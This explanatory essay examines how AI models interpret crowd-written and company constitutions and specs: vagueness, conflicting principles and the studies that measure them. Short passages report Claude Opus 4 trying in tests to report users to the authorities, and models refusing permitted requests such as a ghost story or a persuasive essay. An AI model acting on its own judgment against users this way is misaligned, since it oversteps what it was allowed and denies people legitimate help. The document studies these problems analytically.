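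Raising the threshold for accepting a statement can also leave questions unanswered. Dietrich and List show that a group is certain to reach a verdict on every question only if the votes needed to accept a statement and the votes needed to accept its opposite add up to no more than one above the number of voters. Two requirements of 85 per cent add up to far more than that, so a statement and its opposite can both fail. Neither ranking of the common good and individual liberty met the requirement, so the public constitution includes neither and doesn't contradict itself on that question.

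Most of the clashes that trouble an assistant arise between principles that are logically compatible. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary" and also the one that is as helpful as possible. A voter can consistently accept both, and if every voter did, both would get a perfect score. They clash only when a user asks for a frightening story. The contradiction depends on the fact of that request, which nobody voted on because it arrived after the vote, so no threshold for principles, however high, can prevent it. Rewording the statements as "Choose the response that is most..." makes outright contradiction rarer still but does not prevent clashes, since two such preferences are compatible until somebody produces a pair of answers that they rank differently.

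### Starting from the cases

OpenAI's survey avoided part of this problem by supplying the prompts in advance. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For every prompt, a model had written three answers to represent different opinions, and GPT-4o supplied a fourth. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote their own.

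When a model ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, its rankings matched people's about 80 per cent of the time. According to OpenAI, agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, while disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That 80 per cent is encouraging but hard to interpret. The ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influenced its reading of the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what it had already learned about people's preferences rather than from the written rules. The researchers also chose the prompts, so the figure might be quite different with other prompts.

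Deriving a rule from judgments about cases is also hard, because many rules fit the same rankings. OpenAI tried two methods. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But the researcher's method would not scale to a much larger crowd.

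LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes how OpenAI responded to the main proposals. The company adopted a clarification that the assistant may write political content on any topic for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants supported allowing more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a change to permit erotica for consenting adults, saying this needed more research and product work.

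The refusal of tailored political content shows a weakness of judging cases one at a time. A participant who sees a single request for a leaflet addressed to young farmers may find nothing wrong with it. The danger comes from a million such leaflets, each written for a different reader, and participants can't see that from one prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged the answers in isolation, without weighing principles against each other or considering wider social effects. An abstract principle about manipulation can address such effects, so voting on principles covers dangers that voting on cases misses. However, OpenAI itself decided which of the crowd's judgments had overlooked a danger.

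Fixing the case does not make people agree, either. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, went back to the criteria that OpenAI's participants had rated and written. After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many conflicted even within a single prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. For a question on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one positively rated criterion was to set out both sides so that users could reach their own conclusion, while another expected the response to come to a conclusion itself. (Some ratings in the data came from one person, since only the author of a written-in criterion rated it.)

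Hitzig and colleagues also tested whether the criteria predicted how people would rank new answers. They invited back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones, and had them rank three answers to each of up to 20 prompts. People preferred the answer that better met the criteria in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50. The criteria did about as well with people who had never seen them as with the group that had written them. They ordered about three quarters of the pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, in which individual differences partly cancel out.

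These numbers roughly show how much a crowd's written wishes convey under favourable conditions, when a model applies them to the same prompt people wrote them for. They probably understate it somewhat, because all three answers were versions of the same popular one and may have been hard to tell apart. Even so, if a criterion leaves this much disagreement about the prompt it was written for, it is unlikely to leave less when a model applies it to a different prompt.

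### Whose intention counts

When a rule's words don't settle a case, it is natural to ask what its author meant, but it isn't obvious who the author is when a thousand people contributed to the text. In the 2023 experiment, one person wrote each statement and may have had a particular situation in mind. The other participants voted on the words without seeing that situation. Researchers then merged and rewrote the statements, with their own intentions about how to train a model.

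There may also be nobody who agrees with the whole public constitution. Suppose that 86 per cent of participants support each principle and 14 per cent do not. With only eight principles, every participant could reject at least one, since eight times 14 is more than 100, and the public constitution has 75. In practice the dissenters probably overlap a good deal, so some people may well accept the entire list, but the vote does not guarantee that anyone does.

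The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) that a legislature has no single intention behind its statutes, because its members vote for different reasons and the outcome depends partly on the order of business. His argument seems even stronger for an online crowd, which leaves no hearings or speeches for later readers to consult.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a way to reduce this difficulty. A father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly has some examples in mind, but he doesn't mean only those examples. He wants his children to do what is actually fair, and he may accept that one of his examples was mistaken. On this view, people who vote for "be fair" can share an intention even though they picture different cases. This is a reasonable account of what many voters probably want,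 but whoever applies the rule must still decide what is actually fair, and two voters with opposite views of fairness will not both accept the answer.

Another approach is to set intentions aside and ask how ordinary people would read the words. Experiments have tested this with cases where a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, the subject of an old dispute between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) found that both wording and purpose influenced people's judgments about whether somebody had broken a rule, but that wording counted for more. People gave more weight to purpose when they judged spontaneously, and kept closer to the wording when the task encouraged them to think analytically.

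Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) extended the work to 15 countries in *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*. People again tended to follow the letter of a rule, though how strongly varied markedly between countries. Legal experts followed it more closely than laypeople. In a further experiment, participants moved towards the literal meaning when they had an incentive to reach the same verdict as a partner but could not communicate with them. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest this is because people who disagree about a rule's purpose can still all see its words, so the words are the obvious thing to coordinate on.

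Like those pairs, the participants in 2023 could not talk to one another, and the words were all they were sure to have in common. A literal reading is therefore easier to justify for a crowd-written rule than for a rule with one author, who could be asked about its purpose. But a literal reading of "least scary" also led the public model to refuse a ghost story. The experiments do not show that laypeople would approve of that refusal, because they mostly measured whether people thought somebody had violated a rule, and a person can think that an assistant broke a rule and still be glad that it did.

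## Vague rules: when careful readers reach different verdicts

An instruction to choose the "most respectful" response often doesn't settle which one to pick, since frankness and politeness can both count as respect. "Least scary" is clearer, though it may be a poor instruction when somebody wants a ghost story. Caputo objects that Constitutional AI does nothing about such vagueness, so people can only roughly predict how a model will apply its principles in a new context. How much this matters depends on how often careful readers disagree. Researchers have begun to measure that, using ideas that go back to a legal argument about a park.

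### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it also keeps out bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that people could not use a general word to communicate unless it had some standard instances that nobody doubts, which make up its "core of settled meaning". Around them lies a "penumbra of debatable cases", which resemble the standard instances in some ways and differ in others. An electric scooter has wheels and a motor, like a car, but a child can pick it up. A rule is vague about a case when the case falls in the penumbra of the rule's words.

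Vagueness therefore depends on the case as well as the rule. The park rule is clear when applied to cars, but becomes vague when someone arrives on a scooter. Careful drafting can narrow the penumbra but can't remove it, because people keep inventing things that partly resemble the old ones. Logic can't settle these cases either. "No vehicles may enter, a scooter is a vehicle, so no scooter may enter" is a valid argument, but nobody can deduce from the rule that a scooter is a vehicle. Somebody has to decide, and Hart conceded that a sound decision rests on some idea of what the law ought to be.

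Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that a rule's purpose matters even in the core. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked what Hart would say about a Second World War truck in perfect working order that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a standard example of a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller presumably largely accepted Hart's view of the penumbra but disputed the idea that language alone fixes a core. On Fuller's account, the rule is easy to apply to a noisy car only because the car must stay out whether the aim is to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there.

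Fuller's other example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police bring two men before a judge. One had fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Although only the passenger slept, Fuller suggests that a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would still be faithful to the law.

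This works well when the purpose is obvious, as it is in the station. It works less well in the park, where the truck can stay if the rule is there for quiet and safety but has to go if the rule is there to keep machinery out of view. Purposes can be as vague as words, and the purpose of a rule that a crowd approved without discussion is especially hard to establish. The two men's examples also differ in kind. Hart's roller skates are a case of vagueness, which a definition of "vehicle" would fix. Fuller's truck, like the refused ghost story, is closer to a gap, because the word plainly applies but the result may be one nobody intended.

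A more radical argument holds that a rule cannot settle even the easy cases. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein states the paradox that a rule can't determine any course of action, because any action fits the rule under some interpretation. Saul Kripke's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out, uses addition. Suppose a woman who has only ever dealt with numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so to be consistent she should answer 5. All her past sums fit both functions, as any finite list of sums fits infinitely many. Citing a general instruction doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret that too. Wittgenstein replies that grasping a rule need not involve interpreting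 it. People learn to follow signposts through training, among others who regularly use them, and when they run out of reasons they carry on as everyone does. Philosophers still dispute whether this answers the sceptic. If it does, a written principle guides people only as far as they share a practice of applying it. They share one for addition and, more loosely, for "do not insult people", but hardly for "choose the most worthwhile response".

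### Five judges and 56 rules

The sceptic's doubt applies to all rules equally, so it can't explain why some cause far more disagreement than others. He et al. measured those differences. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as requirements instead of comparisons, so that "choose the response that most supports" freedom became "your response must support" freedom. They then had each of five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge, yes or no, whether the chatbot's reply in each of 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT.

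On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94 per cent of conversations, about a rule requiring that a reply "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 86 per cent about a rule that the reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The rules on torture and freedom of thought were among those with the least disagreement, at 24 and 21 per cent respectively.

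The figure of 20 rules may be less bad than it sounds, because a single dissenter is enough to break a consensus of five. If one judge dissents in half of all conversations and nobody dissents in the rest, nine out of ten verdicts still match the majority. The 94 per cent, however, is as bad as it looks, because five people tossing coins would also fail to all agree about 94 per cent of the time.

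The models were probably not guessing, though. They had to answer yes or no even when a rule was irrelevant, and many everyday conversations have nothing to do with equality. If the chatbot fixes a spreadsheet formula, one judge may decide that the reply breaks the equality rule because it never mentions equality, while another may decide that it complies because it does nothing against equality. Rewriting the principles as requirements may have made this worse. In Constitutional AI, the feedback model would instead compare two spreadsheet answers, and if it gave them roughly even odds, the comparison would have little effect on training.

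To distinguish narrow splits from lone dissents, He and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the verdicts, a standard measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is. For a conversation $s$ it is

$$D(s)=-\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of readers who give verdict $y$. If everyone agrees, the entropy is 0, and if a yes-or-no question divides the readers evenly, it is 1 bit. Suppose twelve readers split 9 to 3. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits. A split of 8 to 4 gives 0.92. One dissenter among twelve already gives 0.41, so the measure rises steeply at first and then levels off.

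With five judges, a 4 to 1 split gives 0.72 bits of entropy and a 3 to 2 split gives 0.97. The equality rule averaged 0.81 across all conversations. Since the judges disagreed in 94 per cent of them, this implies that they split 3 to 2 about half the time. The requirement that a reply resemble what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say averaged 0.51. It comes from one of the original principles of Constitutional AI.

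A company, not a crowd, wrote these rules. It employs specialists and could revise the text as often as it liked, so laypeople are not the only people who write vague rules. Professional lawmakers write them too. In 1971 the US Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies under a doctrine that lets American courts void laws too vague to guide anyone. He and colleagues cite the case and note that Constitutional AI has no such safeguard. They also quote "most worthwhile" and "most acceptable" from the public constitution as examples of excessive vagueness, but they did not run their test on that constitution, so it is unknown whether the crowd's rules would have done worse.

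The five judges were fairly small models, but larger ones also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models of that year agreed only moderately on whether replies complied with OpenAI's Model Spec.

### Telling the judges how to read

He and colleagues tried two remedies. One leaves the rule unchanged but gives every judge the same interpretive strategy, meaning a stated way of reading the rule. They adapted twelve strategies from *Reading Law*, a handbook by the judge Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. Under the narrow strategy, the judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words and does not guess at the intention behind them. Under the broad strategy, the judge considers what a reasonable designer would have wanted the rule to achieve. Others are more specific, such as treating a list as complete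 or assuming that every word adds to the rule's meaning.

They tested these on the five rules that had divided the panel most, using 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy in bits.

| The reply must... | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
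| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The best strategy for each rule cut the entropy by between a quarter and a third, which is useful but leaves a lot of disagreement. No strategy was best for all five rules, and a few slightly increased disagreement. It is also not always clear why a strategy helped. For the rule on human control, the most effective strategy was to treat a list as complete, although that rule hardly contains a list. Some strategies may lead all the judges to the same answer without making the rule any clearer.

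He and colleagues also tested how the models read rules by default. They picked out the conversations in which the narrow and broad strategies led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which one matched its verdict without instructions. On average, all five models favoured the broad reading, though not for every rule. For example, most read a ban on offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly, while all read the rule on existential risks broadly. People in the experiments by Hannikainen and colleagues tended instead to follow the letter of a rule. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but a developer can't assume that a model given no strategy will read a rule as the people who wrote it would.

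On the rule about assumptions, the judges agreed more when they all read it broadly, and also when they all read it narrowly. But the two strategies lead to opposite verdicts in some conversations, so someone has to choose between them on grounds other than entropy.

### Rewording the rules

The other remedy is to change the text. For this experiment, one of the five models judged each conversation twelve times, once with each strategy, to stand in for twelve readers. Its verdicts varied most on rules that had caused little disagreement among the five models. The rules on torture and freedom of thought were now among the five with the most disagreement, while the equality rule was among those with the least. How vague a rule appears therefore depends heavily on the readers. Five models can disagree sharply about a rule even though one of them would give the same verdict under almost any strategy.

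A smaller model then proposed new wordings. In one method, it saw three contentious conversations, in each of which at least four of the twelve readings dissented, and wrote ten candidate rules. The researchers kept the candidate that caused the least disagreement and repeated the process until the gains became negligible. The other method used reinforcement learning to train the smaller model, with a reward that gave a weight of 80 per cent to agreement and 20 per cent to staying close to the original words. He and colleagues tested the results on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewording, and selected these revisions:

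| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery... | not promote or condone torture, slavery... | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation... | not infringe upon anyone's privacy, reputation... | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, religion... | contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
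| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The last two revisions almost eliminated disagreement, even though they read no more precisely than the originals. Entropy measures how much readers agree, whichever verdict they reach, so a rule will score close to zero if nearly every reply satisfies it or nearly every reply breaks it. "Your response must contain a verb" would score close to zero because almost every reply contains one. Most ordinary replies don't recommend any action that affects the fate of humanity, so the new wording may have led the judge to the same verdict almost every time.

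The revised rule on torture more obviously weakens the original. Suppose a student asks for a list of dates in the history of the slave trade, and the chatbot supplies one without comment. The list complies with the new rule because it doesn't promote slavery, but it arguably breaks the old one because it doesn't "discourage and oppose" slavery. The chatbot previously had to speak against certain things and now only has to avoid speaking for them, which is much easier to check but much less demanding. (One passage in the paper swaps the two versions by mistake.) Seven people, none of whom had written the original rule, compared the wordings and scored each revision from −1 if the meaning had changed significantly to 1 if it had mostly survived. This one averaged 0.43, so most of them did not see a substantial change.

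Other revisions strayed further from the original rules. The method based on contentious examples turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that each reply contain an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the annotators gave this version a score of −0.86. That is a good reason to keep people involved in the process.

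The revised rule, "Do not infringe upon anyone's privacy", caused fewer disputes over ordinary conversations, but it would not settle the case of the handover note, because it leaves open whether telling a colleague about the chemotherapy is an infringement. Another revision of the same rule, which forbids the assistant to disclose "any personal information", does settle the case. But if read literally, it would also remove the two dates from the note, as would Anthropic's own privacy principle. The annotators gave this revision an average score of 0.57, so most of them thought it preserved the meaning of a rule about respecting privacy. They might have scored it differently if they had seen its effect on the note.

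He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure makes verdicts more consistent but does not guarantee that they match what the rule's writers intended. They also used the same judge model to select the new wordings and to test them, so the revised rules might be less clear to other models. Their results are good evidence that small changes in wording can greatly affect how a model interprets a rule, but much weaker evidence that anyone can remove a rule's vagueness without changing its meaning.

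### Whether disagreement is a fault

Even if drafters could remove vagueness perfectly, they wouldn't always want to. They often choose a broad word because they can't foresee the situations it will apply to, and a precise one would soon be out of date. If Fuller's law had defined sleep by closed eyes and slow breathing, it would have been clearer but would have fined the wrong man. Uncertainty can also make people pay attention. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin points to "shared space" streets, where planners removed many of the usual signs and markings. Drivers there seem to go more slowly and have fewer accidents because they have to watch one another.

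In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) cite Shiffrin's example and warn that a language model settling such questions can choose one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide. They call this "ambiguity collapse". They distinguish words with separate meanings, such as "harmful", which may mean physically or emotionally harmful, from words with one meaning but an unclear boundary, such as "tall". Both kinds count as vague here because they leave it unclear whether a rule covers a case.

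Some of the harms they describe fall on the person asking. An employer who asks a model for the most "qualified" candidate may get a confident answer and never learn that the model weighed productivity above leadership. In 2023 an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which of its library books depicted "sex acts", because a new law banned such books. A yes or no answer about the Bible would hide that it is a borderline case. Other harms build up over time. If many products rely on a few models that all interpret "fair" the same way, other ideas of fairness may fall out of use, and people may come to think the word never had another meaning. The power to decide what contested words mean also passes from courts, legislatures and the public to the companies that build the models.

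One possible example of a silent choice comes from Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's tests, it sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it judged "egregiously immoral". Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that this might come from a principle favouring whatever is "less risky for humanity in the long run". A model could read that as a reason to email a regulator about a faked clinical trial. The explanation is speculative, and they acknowledge that a causal link is hard to draw. But the reading is not absurd, and someone could easily approve the principle without thinking of it.

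Gur-Arieh and colleagues also criticise the two remedies. They argue that the judges' disagreement about "humanity's benefit" in 85 per cent of conversations shows that reasonable people hold different moral views, and that He and colleagues are wrong to treat it as noise. They add that agreement among all five judges might have been worse, because it would have created an illusion of consensus.

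This argument is right about agreement, but it probably overstates what the 85 per cent shows. Two judges who differ over whether a spreadsheet formula shows a desire for humanity's benefit probably disagree about what to do with a rule that has no bearing on the conversation, rather than about morality. An option to answer "not applicable" might remove much of that disagreement without suppressing anyone's values, and the disagreement that remained would be better evidence of real moral differences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also concede that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. The assistant writing the handover note, for example, can ask the user what she wants, but it can't put a survey of theories of privacy in the note. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often the harms occur.

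They also propose a use for disagreement, which they take from a talk by Dave Willner on content moderation. A model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to the people who write the policy, who can decide the case and clarify the text. The measure from He and colleagues could pick out cases in the same way, and people rather than a model would then decide what the rule should mean. For the public constitution, that would mean inviting the participants back.

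## Conflicting rules: what decides when nobody ranked them

When a colleague asks the office assistant why the teammate is away on Fridays, the rule on giving full answers conflicts with the rule on medical information, even if both are clearly worded.

Some conflicts are visible in the text itself. "Always explain an absence" and "never explain an absence" contradict each other whenever someone is away, so a careful editor would strike one out. The assistant could obey both of its rules for years, and they conflict here only because the answer is medical. Both rules are worth keeping, but the constitution doesn't specify which should give way.

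### Ross and the appeal to judgment

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought all of ordinary morality is like this. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others and not harming them. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one settles what a person ought to do if no other duty bears on the case. A man who has promised to meet a friend ought to go. If he passes a serious accident on the way and could help the victims, he also has a duty to stop, and Ross thought he should stop. The promise still counts, so he should feel some compunction about breaking it and make it up to his friend.

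Ross did not give a complete ranking of duties. He thought that some, such as keeping promises, usually weigh heavily, but that people must use judgment to balance duties in a given case, and can reach a reasonable opinion but not certainty. He quoted Aristotle's line that "the decision rests with perception".

Critics object that "judgment" only names what the theory was supposed to explain. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called a view of this kind "but half a conception". Two people can accept every duty on the list but weigh them differently, which leaves them no common standard by which to argue. Ross could answer that a false formula is worse than none, and that people weigh duties competently every day without one. That is a fair defence of relying on judgment when a person shares a moral upbringing with the people around him and can give them his reasons. It helps much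 less with a model, because somebody has to build the model's judgment, and a list of 75 unranked principles contains no instructions for doing so.

### What happens when training draws one principle at a time

In Constitutional AI as Anthropic first used it, the feedback model judges each comparison by a single principle drawn at random, so it never weighs one principle against another. Bai and colleagues reported that this made the preference model more robust than using the same principle for every comparison. Any weighing is therefore an unplanned side effect of the labels averaging out over many similar comparisons.

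Take an invented case. A constitution has 75 principles, as many as the public one. The feedback model compares two answers to the colleague's question, one that gives the reason for the absence and one that only confirms the dates. Suppose that 5 principles favour the full answer and 12 favour the cautious one. The other 58, on subjects such as conspiracy theories, have no bearing on the choice, so the model splits them evenly. If each principle comes up once, the cautious answer gets 12 + 29 = 41 labels out of 75, or about 55 per cent, and with random draws that is the average. In general, if $c$ principles out of $n$ favour the cautious answer and $f$ favour the full one, the cautious answer's expected share is

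$$p=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{c-f}{2n}$$

This formula depends only on the number of principles on each side, so that number sets the priority between privacy and a full answer. The participants in 2023 voted on whether each statement was good, but not on how many principles each subject should have.

Editing can reverse the result. Suppose the drafters notice that the 12 cautious principles overlap and merge them into 4. The list now has 67 principles, and the full answer narrowly leads with 5 + 29 = 34 of the 67 labels, even though the text still contains the same ideas. The 2023 researchers did a similar amount of merging when they reduced ten statements about objectivity to four.

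Under random sampling, a very important principle also cannot count for more than a trivial one. With 75 principles, each can move the average by at most two thirds of a percentage point from an even split. Bai and colleagues recorded how confident the feedback model was, so a principle can count for less than a full label but never for more. In Ross's example, helping at an accident outweighs keeping a promise, and would outweigh keeping several. With random sampling, a principle that everybody regards as nearly absolute loses to any two that clearly favour the other answer.

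The 58 irrelevant principles also matter, because there are so many of them. If the feedback model slightly favours informative answers and chooses the full answer 56 per cent of the time when the principle is irrelevant, that alone cancels the cautious answer's lead.

A small lead can also grow into something like a rule during the rest of training, depending on a technical setting. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard mathematical account. The preference model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores reflects how the labels split. A split of 41 to 34 becomes a gap of $\ln(41/34)$, or about 0.19. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The setting is the weight of this penalty, $\lambda$. If the assistant starts out giving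 both answers equally often, then ideally trained, it favours the cautious answer by $(41/34)^{1/\lambda}$ to 1. When $\lambda$ is 1, it gives the cautious answer 55 per cent of the time, matching the labels. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, it does so 87 per cent of the time.

In real training, a pair of answers usually gets a single label, so the average emerges only across many similar pairs, and no preference model reproduces it exactly. Nobody has published the corresponding counts for the public constitution. They might favour the full answer, but they would still be a by-product of how the rules were drafted.

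### How people and models use the freedom

Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict. They applied the 21 seed statements from the 2023 experiment to two public collections of paired answers, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had marked the answer they thought better. GPT-4o judged each pair under each principle separately and could say that neither answer fitted better. They classed a pair as consensus if at least one principle favoured one answer and none favoured the other, as conflict if two principles favoured different answers, and as indifference if no principle favoured either.

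Between 15 and 20 per cent of the pairs conflicted. A longer list would probably produce more conflicts, since adding a principle can create new ones but never removes existing ones. Narrower principles conflict less but leave more cases uncovered.

Where principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the human choice sided with each principle against each of the others, and turned the results into ratings similar to chess ratings. In Anthropic's collection, people gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom. This order is not very surprising, because this part of the collection was about avoiding harm. But no principle won every time, as Ross would have predicted.

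More surprisingly, people often chose the worse response by the principles' standards even when the principles agreed. They did so in 28.9 per cent of such cases in Anthropic's collection and in 14 to 20 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a response from the theory of interpretation, instead describes these cases as misreading or ignoring the text. Neither description seems quite fair to the raters, who had never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let them judge for themselves what was helpful or harmful, and Buyl and colleagues later used GPT-4o to apply the list. These disagreements are better evidence that a reasonable-looking list leaves out things people care about, or that GPT-4o interprets it differently from the raters.

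Models ranked the principles differently from people. Buyl and colleagues measured the difference between two rankings as the share of pairs of principles placed in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 0 and unrelated ones about 50 per cent. Two preference models that they trained on the human choices in Anthropic's collection came fairly close to the human ranking, at 14 and 21 per cent. But using one of these to train a small Llama model hardly changed that model's ranking, which differed from the human one by 69 per cent before training and 71 per cent after. The released versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 differed from the human ranking by 35, 37 and 53 per cent respectively.

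These rankings come from asking each model which of two answers it prefers, and a model may behave differently when it writes its own. Still, replacing human raters with a feedback model changes both the cost and the priorities used to settle conflicts between principles, even though the principles stay the same.

### A stress test with 300,000 dilemmas

If the text doesn't settle a conflict, models from different companies will probably settle it differently. Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that Anthropic researchers had found in Claude's real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. They also produced versions of each request in which the user strongly favours one value. In one, a user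 about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the more than 300,000 scenarios that remained after filtering. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and in more than 70,000 the divergence was strong, with some models favouring a value that others opposed. When asked whether an internet provider should charge poor rural customers less, Claude Opus 4 argued for fairness and GPT-4.1 argued for profitability.

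Models from the same company often favoured the same values. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility more often, while OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency, and Gemini and Grok towards emotional depth. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company differed as much as models from rival companies.

Companies write different rules for their models, so differences between those models reveal little about any one set of rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of April 2025. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the Spec to assess whether each answer complied. An answer was flagged if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues were most interested in scenarios where all five models were flagged, because if five quite different answers all break the rules,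 perhaps no answer could have followed them.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from... | At least one model flagged | All five flagged | All five, as a share of the scenarios with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole pool | 23.9% | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| those that divided all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| those that divided the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

Joint failures were nearly five times as common in scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed as in the whole pool. They made up 9.7 per cent of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7 per cent of those with the least. Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement between models strongly predicts faults in the Spec.

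The last column, which is a new calculation from their figures, makes that conclusion less certain. Among questions where at least one model failed, the share where all five failed rises only from 4.6 to 6.2 per cent, and the first sample had so few joint failures that the difference could be due to chance. Much of the fivefold increase may be because hard questions produce more failures of every kind. The examples are better evidence. The Spec required models to assume good intentions and also restricted dangerous information, so when somebody asked for risky material with a plausible research use, a model would break one principle by helping and the other by refusing.

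Models can also respond the same way when the rules conflict. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusal fits the Spec's principles on accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the Spec also told models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and included an example of the assistant helping with a tobacco company's business plan without moralising.

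The judges reached only moderate agreement. On average, two judges gave the same verdict about 72 per cent of the time. If they had flagged answers at random but at the same rates, they would have agreed about 52 per cent of the time. Fleiss's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a group achieves, was 0.42 (20 points out of 48), where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judges sometimes favoured different principles in the same case. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal because the Spec lets an assistant push back against requests that don't serve the user's interests, while Claude disapproved because the Spec lets users transform their own material.

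Zhang and colleagues add several caveats. The values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude models did most of the scoring. Differences between models can come from pretraining and other sources as well as from gaps in a specification. The scenarios were built to be hard, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users meet such conflicts.

### An order of authority

The main practical remedy is to decide in advance which instructions take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The current five-level order dates from September 2025, when OpenAI placed its unchangeable rules above the system messages it can vary between products, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

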